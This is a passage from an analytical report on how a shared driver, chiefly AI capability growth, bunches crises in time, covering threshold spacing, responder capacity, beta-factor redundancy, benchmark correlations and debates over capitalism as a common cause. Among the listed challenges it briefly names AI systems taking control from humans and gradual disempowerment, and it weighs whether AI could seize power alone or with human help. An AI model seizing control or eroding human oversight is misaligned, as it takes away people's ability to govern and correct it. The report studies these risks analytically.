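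The spacing of the thresholds also determines whether a shared driver bunches challenges more than chance would. If the thresholds lie an equal number of doublings apart, steady growth brings the challenges at regular intervals, which almost never happens with independent events. If the thresholds are scattered at random on a logarithmic scale, the gaps between challenges are as uneven as those of a Poisson process. If these gaps average a year and the driver's doubling time then halves, the share of gaps shorter than six months rises from 39% to 63%. Challenges bunch more tightly than randomly scattered thresholds would produce only if the thresholds are themselves bunched, for example because the same new ability makes several challenges possible.

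#### Uncertainty about the speed of growth

Suppose analysts expect one challenge in 12 months and another in 36. If d turns out to be 25% longer than they thought, the challenges arrive in 15 and 45 months. If it is 25% shorter, they arrive in 9 and 27. Uncertainty about d therefore moves all the dates in the same direction, and if nothing else is uncertain, the dates are perfectly correlated across futures. A fast future is more dangerous because both challenges come earlier and closer together, but in this example they are still 18 months apart.

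An error about the driver's current level changes when the challenges arrive but not the gaps between them. If AI is already twice as capable as analysts think, every challenge arrives one doubling time earlier than they expect.

#### Growth that speeds up

Wide spacing gives less protection if each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. Ten doublings would take about 27 months instead of 60. Even an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 30 months, so every remaining challenge would arrive within that time, however high its threshold. Real growth would run into physical or economic limits before then, but it could still cross the thresholds below those limits in quick succession.

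An intelligence explosion would involve this kind of acceleration. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a model in which better AI systems speed up the research that improves them. In that model, progress at full speed takes 18 months to go from an initial milestone to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. If five challenges arrived over that period, with the first at the start and the last at the end, the gaps between them would average four and a half months.

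In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the AI company's scores on a benchmark index had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If progress towards the thresholds sped up as much as these scores did, gaps of a year would shrink to a little over six months.

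#### What the threshold model leaves out

A challenge may not arrive as soon as AI becomes capable enough to cause it. Companies have to adopt a system before it can displace many workers, and criminals have to learn to use one before it helps them. Suppose AI reaches the capability thresholds for two challenges on the same day, but each challenge then takes between zero and 24 months to materialise, with every delay equally likely and independent of the other. The two challenges would still arrive eight months apart on average. Because of such delays, faster capability growth can't reduce the average gap below a certain minimum unless it also shortens the delays.

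How hard a series of challenges is to manage depends on how long people take to deal with each one, as well as on the time between them. If governments made decisions ten times as fast whenever technology moved ten times as fast, a compressed future would be no harder to manage than an ordinary one. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, along with consequential and hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. To illustrate the problem, they imagine the last century's progress compressed into a decade. At that rate, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the deliberations, believed that the group would have chosen a much riskier course if it had had to decide within 24 hours.

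### What correlation does to responders

If responders can handle three of the ten possible crises a year and the crises are independent, an average of one crisis about every 69 years will exceed their capacity. With the shared driver, the average is one about every four years. The average number of crises is the same in both cases, but the shared driver leaves responders with spare capacity in most years and far too little in a few. They would then need capacity for six crises a year to keep the share of overloaded years at about 1%.

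The usual way to pay for less capacity is to borrow it from others when needed. This works badly when crises are correlated, because the lender is more likely to need help at the same time. If one of the ten crises strikes, the chance that any particular other one strikes in the same year is p + (1 − p)r, which is 32.5% with the shared driver and 10% if the crises are independent. If each crisis affects a different country, a country that asks a neighbour for help is therefore more than three times as likely to find it dealing with its own crisis.

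Countries lend one another fire crews and aircraft. In 2023, Canada's worst fire year on record, the United States sent 2,774 firefighters to Canada. But in August 2026 both countries were at their highest level of fire preparedness, with their resources fully committed, and were effectively unable to help each other, according to Inside Climate News' *Massive Wildfires Test the Limits of International Cooperation*. British Columbia and the American Pacific Northwest had to seek help from Australia, New Zealand and Mexico instead. Cordy Tymstra, a Canadian wildfire scientist, told the outlet that the sharing model assumes some areas will always be free of disaster, but thought it too soon to say whether such failures are becoming more common. A 2024 study mentioned in the article found only anecdotal evidence that countries share less when several have bad fire years.

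The weather behind these fires coincides more often than it used to. In *Increasing synchronicity of global extreme fire weather*, Yin, Abatzoglou and colleagues (2026) divided the world into 14 regions and counted the days on which at least two had extreme fire weather. Between 1979 and 2024 the number rose significantly in 12 of the regions. In several, including the contiguous United States, it was three to seven times as high after 2000 as before. For nearly all the pairs of regions they studied, they attribute over half of the increase to human-caused climate change.

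Australia is still a good firefighting partner for the United States because the two countries' fire seasons rarely overlap. In July 2026, Australia and New Zealand could spare 74 specialists for the Pacific Northwest. Warming is making fire weather worse in both Australia and the United States, so their fire risks are correlated across possible climates. They are an example of challenges with a common driver and widely spaced thresholds. This situation can get worse as the driver strengthens, and Yin and colleagues warn that longer periods of fire danger are already shortening the time in which countries can lend to one another.

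Insurance also depends on independence. Suppose an insurer covers 100 households, each with a 10% chance of a claim every year. If claims are independent, reserves for 18 claims are enough in 99% of years. If claims follow the high and low years of the ten-crisis example, the insurer needs reserves for 48 to reach the same 99%. Taking on more customers helps much less when claims share a driver, because pooling averages out only the risk specific to each household. With 10,000 households, the reserves needed fall from 18% to about 11% of the number insured if claims are independent, but only from 48% to about 41% if they share the driver.

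How close together crises must be to cause trouble depends on how long the resources they use take to recover. A fire crew that finishes one job on Monday can rest and start another on Thursday. A government that borrows heavily in one crisis may take a decade to restore its finances, so it could still be weakened when a second crisis comes five years later.

### How a small shared fraction defeats redundancy

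Nuclear engineers deal with the same difficulty in safety systems. A reactor may have several pumps that can each supply enough cooling water, so it is in danger only if they all fail. If each pump fails 1% of the times operators need it, and the failures are independent, two pumps fail together once in 10,000 times and three once in a million.

The *beta-factor model* allows for failures with a common cause, such as a flood that drowns every pump or a maintenance error repeated on all of them. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from causes that disable all the components at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each component fails with probability q, the probability that all n fail together is approximately

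P(all fail) = βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ

If q is 1% and β is 10%, nine failures in ten are still independent, but two pumps fail together about once in 930 occasions instead of once in 10,000. A third pump improves this only to about once in 1,000, because the flood would disable it too. Extra pumps can shrink the second term of the formula to almost nothing, but they don't change the first.

A more extreme case uses ten components and a β of 1%, meaning that shared causes are responsible for one failure in a hundred. Without shared causes, the probability that all ten fail is 10⁻²⁰, which is negligible in practice. With them, it is about 10⁻⁴, or 10¹⁶ times as high. Adding more copies of the same component can't fix this, so engineers also try to make backups differ from one another.

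The same calculation applies to a country that relies on three allies for emergency help. Suppose each ally is too busy to help 10% of the time. If their busy periods are independent, all three are unavailable at once 0.1% of the time. If a tenth of each ally's busy periods come from causes that affect all three, this rises to about 1.1%, even though each ally is available as often as before.

The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a common cause disables either everything or nothing. Risk assessments of nuclear plants mostly use more detailed models, in which a common cause can also disable some components and spare others. To apply the beta-factor model to crises, suppose all ten possible crises strike together in one year out of 37, and in other years each has an independent 7.5% chance. Each still has a 10% chance overall, and the correlation between any two is still 0.25.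 Compared with the case where the driver was high in a fifth of years, four or more crises occur in fewer years (about 3% rather than 12.4%), but all ten strike together far more often (about once in 37 years rather than once in almost 50,000). Responders therefore need to know not only the average and the correlation, but also whether the driver tends to cause several crises fairly often or nearly all of them on rare occasions.

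### The warning that a known driver gives

Although a shared driver makes crises harder to handle, responders who can observe it in time can use it to decide when to prepare. In the ten-crisis example, nearly all the years with four or more crises occur when the driver is high. Suppose responders know the driver's level before each year begins and can adjust their capacity to match. They could prepare for two crises in low years and six in high ones, an average of 2.8, and would be overloaded in about 1.2% of years. If the crises were independent, they would have to prepare for three every year to do about as well. With good warning, the correlated crises therefore need slightly less capacity on average than the independent ones.

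Some independent crises can be predicted individually, such as winter influenza, which hospitals prepare for. But if each crisis arrives at random, a cluster can't be predicted, because nothing in the months beforehand distinguishes a year with four crises from a year with none. Responders must either pay for spare capacity all the time or accept that they will sometimes have too little.

Forecasters can often see El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, developing months ahead. Yin and colleagues found that Equatorial Asia has 43 more days of widespread extreme fire weather in El Niño years than in neutral ones, so the warning gives governments time to restrict burning and ask distant countries for crews. The benefit depends on whether they can expand capacity in that time. A fire service can move aircraft in days, but it can't train experienced commanders in a few months.

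With AI, analysts know the rate of growth better than the dates of the challenges. Estimates of the doubling time depend on the period and the tasks. When METR revised its set of test tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. However, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take over each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The time horizons were less certain, and one kind of systematic error could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about 1.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, such an error would move every predicted date by a little over four months and leave the gaps between them unchanged.

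The technology writer Ramez Naam sees a much larger problem in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures from AI use inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If a challenge depends on what AI can do in real work, a 33-fold overestimate means the challenge would arrive about five doublings later than benchmarks suggest, or a year and a half at the recent pace. Naam also finds that the discrepancy is growing, which would mean that capability in real work doubles more slowly than capability on benchmarks. Challenges would then come further apart as well as later.

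Even a perfect forecast of capability would not show when the crises will arrive, because nobody knows the thresholds in advance. If analysts can place a threshold only within a hundredfold range, the uncertainty covers between six and seven doublings, or about three and a half years at the slower doubling time of 6.4 months and two years at 3.6 months. Faster growth therefore narrows the range of possible dates but leaves less time to prepare.

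The timing of the first challenge can help planners predict when the others will arrive. If it comes in month 9 instead of month 12 because AI is growing faster than expected, the one forecast for month 36 should now come in month 27, which leaves planners 18 months between the two rather than 24. But the first challenge may have come early only because its own threshold was lower than anyone thought, in which case the later date does not move. To tell which explanation is right, planners need to measure the driver directly before the next challenge arrives.

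## How far AI-driven challenges share one driver

The threshold model treats AI capability as a single quantity that brings on one challenge after another as it rises. Real capability is a mixture of skills that may improve at different rates. The timing of a challenge may also depend on factories, laboratory work or customer demand. The more it does, the less the challenge shares a driver with the others.

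### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the most ambitious case for a shared driver. They argue that AI could bring a century of progress in a decade by greatly increasing research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that the computing power available for running AI models grows 2.5-fold a year, and that each unit of it does about ten times as much work as the year before. Together these multiply AI's potential research effort by 25 every year. Once AI contributes as much as human researchers do, its growth rate will largely determine how fast total research effort grows.

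Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because the easiest discoveries come first and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Accounting for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, where training runs have stopped growing and AI doesn't accelerate its own improvement, research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade, which is a thousand times what they think is needed.

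The weak point is the allowance for experiments, which is an assumption rather than an estimate. More researchers wouldn't shorten a five-year drug trial. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI would design better experiments and replace some of them with simulations. They add that the slowest fields don't limit the average, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply much of the century's progress.

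That reply protects the claim about overall progress but weakens the case for a shared driver. If most of the progress comes from fields that need few experiments, the challenges from those fields will come much sooner, while the timing of others may hardly change.

### The challenges that would follow

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for developments whose handling could affect how well the whole future goes. Their list includes:

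- AI systems that take control from humans
- new weapons, such as engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones and far larger nuclear arsenals
- small groups that use automated armies and bureaucracies to seize power
- regimes that use AI to make their values permanent
- the rights and welfare of digital minds
- claims to resources in space
- competition that rewards recklessness or makes blackmail easier
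- AI persuasion that damages public reasoning
- the fair sharing of enormous new wealth

They expect the list to be incomplete, since people in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the challenges of the following century.

Many of these challenges are not about AI itself, since countries could quarrel over asteroids or build too many warheads without it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to the Industrial Revolution, most of whose challenges were not about steam engines. They think AI makes such challenges arrive sooner and in a different order.

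The order in which challenges arrive changes because AI speeds up some more than others. Suppose one challenge needs 24 months of AI progress at the current pace, while another needs 18 months of construction that AI doesn't affect. If AI progress doubles in speed, the first challenge arrives in month 12 and now comes before the second.

Other parts of the order are easier to predict. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that people will be able to seize power with AI's help before AI can seize it alone, because a takeover would be easier for AI systems with help from people who already had some power. They expect nanotechnology to come late. An early failure can also remove the means of handling later challenges. For instance, a dictator who controls the most advanced AI is unlikely to let anyone use it to restore democracy.

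MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect success in one challenge to go with success in others. If people use AI to improve public reasoning, for example, decision-makers are less likely to mishandle later challenges through ignorance or manipulation. By the same logic, failure in one challenge makes failure in others more likely.

Suppose each of five challenges has an 80% chance of going well. If the outcomes are independent, all five go well 33% of the time, and three or more go badly 6% of the time. Suppose instead that public reasoning is equally likely to be good or poor, and that each challenge has a 95% chance of going well if the reasoning is good and 65% if it is poor. The average is still 80%, but all five now go well 44% of the time, and three or more go badly 12% of the time. This correlation helps if a single failure would be disastrous, but hurts if the world could recover from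 one or two failures and not from three.

### One general ability or many

If a single ability lay behind every skill that makes AI dangerous, slowing the growth of that ability would delay all the challenges that depend on those skills. Some evidence on this comes from *benchmarks*, standard sets of test questions or tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared how models ranked on 17 benchmarks. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for those in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories.

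Another measure is the share of the variation in all the scores that a single number for each model can capture. If twelve benchmarks were unrelated, the best single number would capture about a twelfth, or 8%. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that it captured 79% across twelve benchmarks and 96 versions of leading models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for ten benchmarks and 156 models. For tests of human intelligence, the share is typically 40% to 60%, according to Krakauer (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

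Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts the share lower, at about half, in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score for each model. The wider range of tasks, which includes understanding videos and operating a computer, may be part of the reason.

Some of this general factor reflects when the models were released. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task, so comparisons across several years will show high correlations. Zhu therefore removed the part of each score that a model's release date could predict. The leading factor's share of the variation the benchmarks have in common fell from about 75% to 60%. Even after this adjustment, models that are unusually good at one thing for their release date still tend to be unusually good at others.

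However, one factor doesn't capture everything. Zhu found that several factors predicted a model's score on a held-out benchmark slightly better than one did, at least with the best-fitting statistical methods. Krakauer found signs that the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to specialise in step-by-step reasoning. The 64% figure comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence.

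Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

Epoch AI finds slight evidence for the contingent world in a second pattern, which it calls "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models showed it most strongly. These models were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, which matched Anthropic's priorities.

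The challenges share a driver in both worlds, but in the contingent world developers can be more selective about which skills they improve. There, the shared driver is the money and computing power used to develop every skill, so a developer could leave out a dangerous skill and still improve the others. In the deep world, a developer can't easily hold back one dangerous skill without holding back the rest.

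### Different skills at different levels

Time horizons, the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long people take, show more clearly how far apart the skills are. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that in software, mathematics contests and science questions, models had time horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. For largely software tasks, Kinniment and colleagues put the longest time horizon in November 2026 at about 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

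In a preliminary version of the 2025 comparison, time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were about a hundred times shorter than in the other domains. If time horizons double every 3.6 months in all of these domains, a hundredfold difference is a lag of two years. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* predicts that time horizons across all economically valuable tasks will range over several orders of magnitude. At that rate of doubling, a thousandfold range would mean a lag of three years between the most and least advanced skills.

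Skills that start at different levels but grow at the same rate can still share a driver. Different growth rates are stronger evidence of separate drivers than different levels are. Over a year, a time horizon that doubles every two months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every six months grows fourfold.

The largest difference may be between tasks a computer can check and tasks that need judgement. Developers can train models on mathematics and code by automatically rewarding correct answers, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If models' judgement continues to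 lag, challenges that need only coding skill, such as automated hacking, will probably come well before those that need good long-term strategy.

### Thresholds crossed in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to stricter safeguards once their models reach certain dangerous capabilities. Their announcements give dates for some thresholds, and large achievements in software and mathematics give other dates.

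| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic adds safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it can't rule out that the model would help people make biological or other weapons of mass destruction |
| July 2025 | OpenAI treats its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity |
| July 2026 | The programmer Jarred Sumner describes using Claude to rewrite Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, in another programming language in under two weeks |
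| October 2026 | OpenAI releases 722 mathematics manuscripts written by one of its models |

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions the last two and several other results from 2026. One AI system proved that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in finite time. Another found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux that would let an ordinary user take full control of a computer, and drafted fixes for them.

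The two biological announcements concerned the same kind of challenge and came only two months apart because both companies were building similar models with similar resources. OpenAI's biological and cyber announcements were almost seven months apart, or a little under two doublings at a doubling time of 3.6 months. This suggests that the biological and cyber thresholds were fairly close together but did not coincide.

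The five dates are too few to show whether thresholds cluster more than they would by chance. Anyone who picks the events afterwards can also make them look clustered or spread out. The announcements record when companies decided to take precautions and don't show that anyone was harmed, so in this report's terms they mark challenges rather than crises.

Effects on hiring are harder to date. In August 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. The fall had begun in late 2022 and grew gradually, as would be expected if employers adopted AI at different times, so it cannot be matched to a single model release.

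### Bottlenecks outside the models

Some challenges have to wait for things that better models can't immediately supply. Suppose a hostile state needs 12 months of AI progress to design a new kind of drone and another 36 months to build the factories. Doubling the speed of AI progress would bring the drones only six months sooner, in month 42 instead of month 48, unless AI also speeds up construction.

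MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI will eventually drive an industrial expansion, because robots could build factories that make more robots. They expect this expansion to start fairly gradually, since people would have to help build the first advanced robots. Much larger nuclear arsenals and large-scale industry in space depend on this expansion, so they would probably come later than challenges that need only software.

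Biology is an intermediate case. A model can suggest changes to a pathogen in minutes, but someone still has to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work. Controls on DNA synthesis can delay that stage however good the model is.

Adoption can take longer still. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology". As Genewein and colleagues describe this view, AI might have no larger an effect than the internet or smartphones did, and arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt. If so, the timing of most challenges will depend mainly on how quickly organisations change, and the pace of frontier AI development will make little difference.

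Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work inside AI companies gives this view some support. The Bun project is evidence against it, because one programmer could use a new capability without waiting for a large organisation to change. The usual obstacles to adoption also slow some users more than others. A hospital has to satisfy regulators, insurers and its own staff before it uses a new system, but a criminal doesn't. Challenges caused by misuse should therefore follow capability more closely than those caused by lawful use.

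One challenge on MacAskill and Moorhouse's list, which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues call *gradual disempowerment*, requires no sudden advance. People hand over one task after another to AI because it does the work better or more cheaply, until governments, businesses and cultures no longer depend on human participation. Each step may be voluntary and sensible, but together they leave people with little influence.

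Such a process might never include a sudden event, so it would not be a crisis in the sense used here. It resembles the slow stresses that Lawrence and colleagues describe, because it could leave people less able to respond to other crises. It depends much more on what AI can do and how widely people use it than on whether frontier systems take two years or ten to reach that level of capability. Slower progress would mainly give people more time to notice the process.

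### The parts of the driver

"AI progress" combines several processes. Genewein and colleagues divide the growth of effective compute into three parts. Each year, better hardware provides about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, investment in hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms do about three times as much with the same computing power. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 11-fold a year.

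The table shows how the doubling time would change if some of the parts stopped growing and the others continued as before.

| What stops growing | Annual growth in effective compute | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.3-fold | 3.4 months |
| Hardware performance per dollar | 7.5-fold | 4.1 months |
| Investment | 4.5-fold | 5.5 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3.8-fold | 6.3 months |
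| Both hardware performance and investment | 3-fold | 7.6 months |

No single component accounts for most of the growth in effective compute. If challenges arrive at fixed levels of effective compute, holding investment constant would lengthen the gaps between them by about 60%. The effect could be larger, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, or smaller, because some estimates put algorithmic progress at sixfold a year. Effective compute is also only an input to capabilities, and Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear whether capabilities grow in proportion to it or more slowly.

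Competition drives much of the investment and also affects how well people handle the results. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls it a "risk amplifier" because it encourages companies to release systems before testing them properly. Competition therefore shortens the gaps between challenges and makes each one more dangerous. If developers slowed down but remained just as competitive, they might still cut corners on safety.

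Existing models also continue to spread even when AI capabilities stop advancing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of the computing power needed for a given AI task falls by a factor of at least four each year, even without growth in investment. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They conclude that much of the thinking AI can do today is likely to become a cheap commodity, whether or not better models follow.

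Some challenges depend mainly on what the best models can do, and others on how widely people use existing models. The sorting below is approximate.

| Challenge | What mainly determines when it arrives |
|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI systems | Frontier capability |
| Engineered pathogens | Frontier capability at first, then falling costs and access to laboratories |
| Large-scale hacking by ordinary criminals | The falling cost of models that can already find security flaws |
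| Mass job losses | Adoption by employers, and frontier capability for work that AI can't yet do |
| Propaganda and mass surveillance | The spread of existing models |
| Drone swarms and larger nuclear arsenals | Factories, materials and political decisions |
| Gradual disempowerment | Adoption and competition |

Grey and Segerie note that harms such as mass unemployment and the erosion of shared truth can result from many people using AI systems that work as intended. These harms therefore depend less on further AI breakthroughs than a loss of control does.

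A challenge can also move from one group to the other. Suppose a model can help design a pathogen, but only with $1 million of computing power, which few outside governments can afford. If the cost falls fourfold a year, it will be about $1,000 after five years. Genewein and colleagues also cite evidence that the price of reaching a given score on some benchmarks has fallen 13-fold a year, and at that rate the same drop would take less than three years. Small groups could then afford the same help even if no better model had appeared.

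## Whether one cause means one remedy

When several crises depend on one driver, the natural response is to act on the driver. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. The crises share a driver.
2. Weakening the driver would reduce the harm from each of them.
3. Somebody is able to weaken it.
4. Weakening it costs less than reducing the same harm one crisis at a time.
5. Weakening it has no side effects that cancel out the gain.

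Evidence that several crises share a cause does not show that a government can or should remove it. A drought may cause both a power shortage and a bad harvest, but no government can make it rain. Cars cause crashes, smog and traffic jams, and a government could ban cars, but people would lose the benefits of driving.

### How much acting on a driver achieves

*Leverage* is the amount by which total expected harm falls for a given effort at one point of action. Suppose the effort weakens a driver by a fraction w, and the driver accounts for a share s of the harm H expected from each crisis. Then

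Leverage = w(s₁H₁ + s₂H₂ + … + sₙHₙ) / effort

In the ten-crisis example, each crisis has a 10% chance of happening in an average year. That would drop to 2.5% if the shared driver were never high, so the driver accounts for three quarters of the risk. The table shows what different actions would achieve, with independent crises for comparison.

| Cluster | Action | Average crises a year | Years with four or more |
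|---|---|---|---|
| Shared driver | None | 1 | 12.4% |
| Shared driver | Halve one crisis's risk | 0.95 | 11.4% |
| Shared driver | Halve how often the driver is high | 0.625 | 6.2% |
| Shared driver | Halve all ten risks separately | 0.5 | 2.4% |
| Shared driver | Halve all ten risks and how often the driver is high | 0.31 | 1.2% |
| Independent | None | 1 | 1.28% |
| Independent | Halve one crisis's risk | 0.95 | 1.06% |

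Halving how often the driver is high prevents 7.5 times as many crises as halving the risk of one crisis. If every crisis does the same harm, acting on the driver prevents more harm for the money spent as long as it costs less than 7.5 times as much as acting on one crisis. If only four of the ten crises depended on the driver, it would have to cost less than three times as much.

Even after governments act on the shared driver, the common-cause cluster overloads responders almost five times as often as the untreated independent cluster. To close that gap by acting on the driver alone, they would have to limit high levels of it to about one year in fifty, instead of one in five.

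The treated common-cause cluster has fewer crises in total, so the comparison also depends on how much more harm a crisis does when responders have no capacity left for it. The cluster is worse overall if such a crisis does more than about four and a half times the harm of one they can handle.

A shared driver also makes separate remedies more valuable. Halving one crisis's risk prevents about one overloaded year in a hundred in the common-cause cluster, but only about one in 450 in the independent cluster, where crises seldom coincide. Halving six of the ten risks separately would reduce overloaded years to 5.9%, slightly fewer than would remain if the driver were high half as often. Anyone choosing between the two approaches therefore needs to know their costs, which can't be inferred from evidence of a shared cause.

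### The dispute over a single cause

The ten-crisis example was built to have a driver, but people disagree about whether the world's actual crises have one. In *Welcome to the world of the polycrisis* (2022), the historian Adam Tooze writes that in the 1970s, people of very different politics could still trace their worries to a single cause. Some blamed late capitalism, others too much or too little economic growth, and others an excess of entitlement. Believing in a single cause let them imagine a sweeping solution, such as social revolution or neoliberalism. Tooze thinks the crises of the 15 years before 2022 had no plausible single cause and, by implication, no single fix.

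Crises with different causes can have the same remedy. A government with sound finances, for instance, can respond better to a flood, a bank failure or a war. But Tooze argues that looking for drivers is still worthwhile, because crisis-fighting rarely changes the underlying trends, and so the more successfully people cope, the more the tension builds.

In *Capitalism and the polycrisis*, the economist Thomas Palley (2026) argues that capitalism produces six crises: economic instability and stagnation, inequality, AI and robotics, a drift towards fascism, American militarism, and ecological catastrophe. On this "bad barrel" view, firms increase their profits by paying workers less, which raises inequality and leaves customers with less to spend. Firms also automate jobs, exploit the environment wherever that is profitable, and make money from war. On the alternative "bad apples" view, which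 Palley attributes to Tooze, each crisis has its own origin, although the crises may make one another worse.

Palley's case for a shared remedy is largely political. If people treat the crises as separate, they have to win six arguments against powerful opponents, who can divide them by getting some of the crises dropped from the debate. Naming the common cause lets them argue for one programme of regulation, limits on corporate power and redistribution, leading to a form of socialism.

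This amounts to claiming that acting on the driver is easier than tackling each crisis separately, but other parts of Palley's account cast doubt on that. Palley believes that the capitalist class has captured the major political parties and that few people accept the bad-barrel view. A single fight against an economic system could be harder to win than six narrower ones, because everyone who benefits from the system has a reason to resist.

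Palley gives some evidence that the driver can weaken. After the Second World War, pressure from organised workers and competition from the Soviet Union forced capitalist countries to provide more for their workers, and governments learned from Keynesian economics how to reduce unemployment. But in a 2023 interview with the World Economic Forum, Tooze linked the rapid growth that began in 1945 to both climate change and new pandemic risks. If both accounts are right, a milder capitalism eased some crises while the ecological crisis got worse, but the argument for acting on a driver depends on all the crises easing.

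In the same interview, Tooze called it "profoundly reductive" to explain the crises by capitalism alone. Nigeria is thoroughly capitalist but contributes little to global carbon dioxide emissions, whereas China, which Tooze described as a "weird state capitalist place", produces 28% of them. Anyone who blames capitalism still has to explain this difference with other factors, such as urbanisation and forced industrialisation. Tooze concluded that more than one force is at work, but that the number is finite.

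The comparison shows that capitalism alone doesn't determine how much a country emits. Weakening capitalism could still change emissions, because an outcome can depend on several causes at once. Comparing countries that trade in the same world market is also a poor way to isolate the effect of an economic system.

In *The mirage of polycrisis*, Callum Cant (2025) objects to the concept of polycrisis. Cant compares it to a spider's web, with the state at the centre trying to cope with separate crises all around it. People who picture the world this way will look for ways to stabilise the state, and are unlikely to ask whether the social order it protects produces the crises. This is a fair warning for any analysis that starts from overloaded responders, since such an analysis can assume that what they protect is worth protecting. However, a concept can be convenient for those in power and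 still describe the world correctly. Cant's criticism concerns what the concept leaves out, so it is not evidence that capitalism causes the crises.

In *Capitalism, Complexity, and Polycrisis*, Michael Albert (2025) agrees with the Marxists that capitalism underlies or shapes many of the stresses that Lawrence and colleagues list separately, including environmental damage and disruption from AI. But Albert argues that war also results from the absence of any authority above states, and that racism and patriarchy have roots older than capitalism. Albert therefore calls capitalism the "ecologically dominant" driver, meaning the one with the most influence over the whole system. On this view, weakening capitalism would help with many crises, but other drivers would remain.

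Albert also thinks Marxists have paid too little attention to how crises amplify one another. A movement that wants to replace capitalism will have to govern through those crises, and needs to know which measures against one crisis would worsen another.

Palley counts AI among the crises that capitalism produces, while in the argument for slowing AI, it is the driver. Both can be right, because drivers have causes of their own. Albert, for example, traces some of the challenges of AI to the profit-seeking firms that control it. People who want to act on a driver therefore have to decide whether to act on the driver itself or on something that causes it.

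### Causes as handles

One way to decide is to ask which causes people can change. In 1940 the philosopher R. G. Collingwood described a practical sense of "cause", in which the cause of an event is whatever people can produce or prevent in order to produce or prevent the event. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such theories treat causes as "handles or devices for manipulating effects".

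On Collingwood's account, the cause depends on who is asking. When a car skids on a bend and overturns, the driver may say the cause was taking the corner too fast. A road surveyor may blame the surface, and a manufacturer the design of the car. Each picks the condition they could have changed. Similarly, a mayor who wants to prevent floods can build embankments but can't change the economic system. A mass political movement might change it, and would have more reason to call capitalism the cause.

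James Woodward argued in 2003 that one thing causes another if some clean intervention on the first would change the second, whether or not anyone can carry it out. The Moon causes tides because moving it would change them, although nobody can move it. Two of the premises are therefore separate, since a driver may cause every crisis in a cluster and still be beyond anyone's control.

To assess a proposed driver this way, people also have to specify the intervention. "Weakening capitalism" could mean taxing wealth, breaking up large companies or putting firms under public ownership. Taxing wealth might reduce inequality but do little about emissions. Public ownership might cut emissions if the new owners chose to close coal plants, yet have little effect on inequality. Nobody can say definitely whether weakening capitalism would reduce all six of Palley's crises until somebody specifies the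 change.

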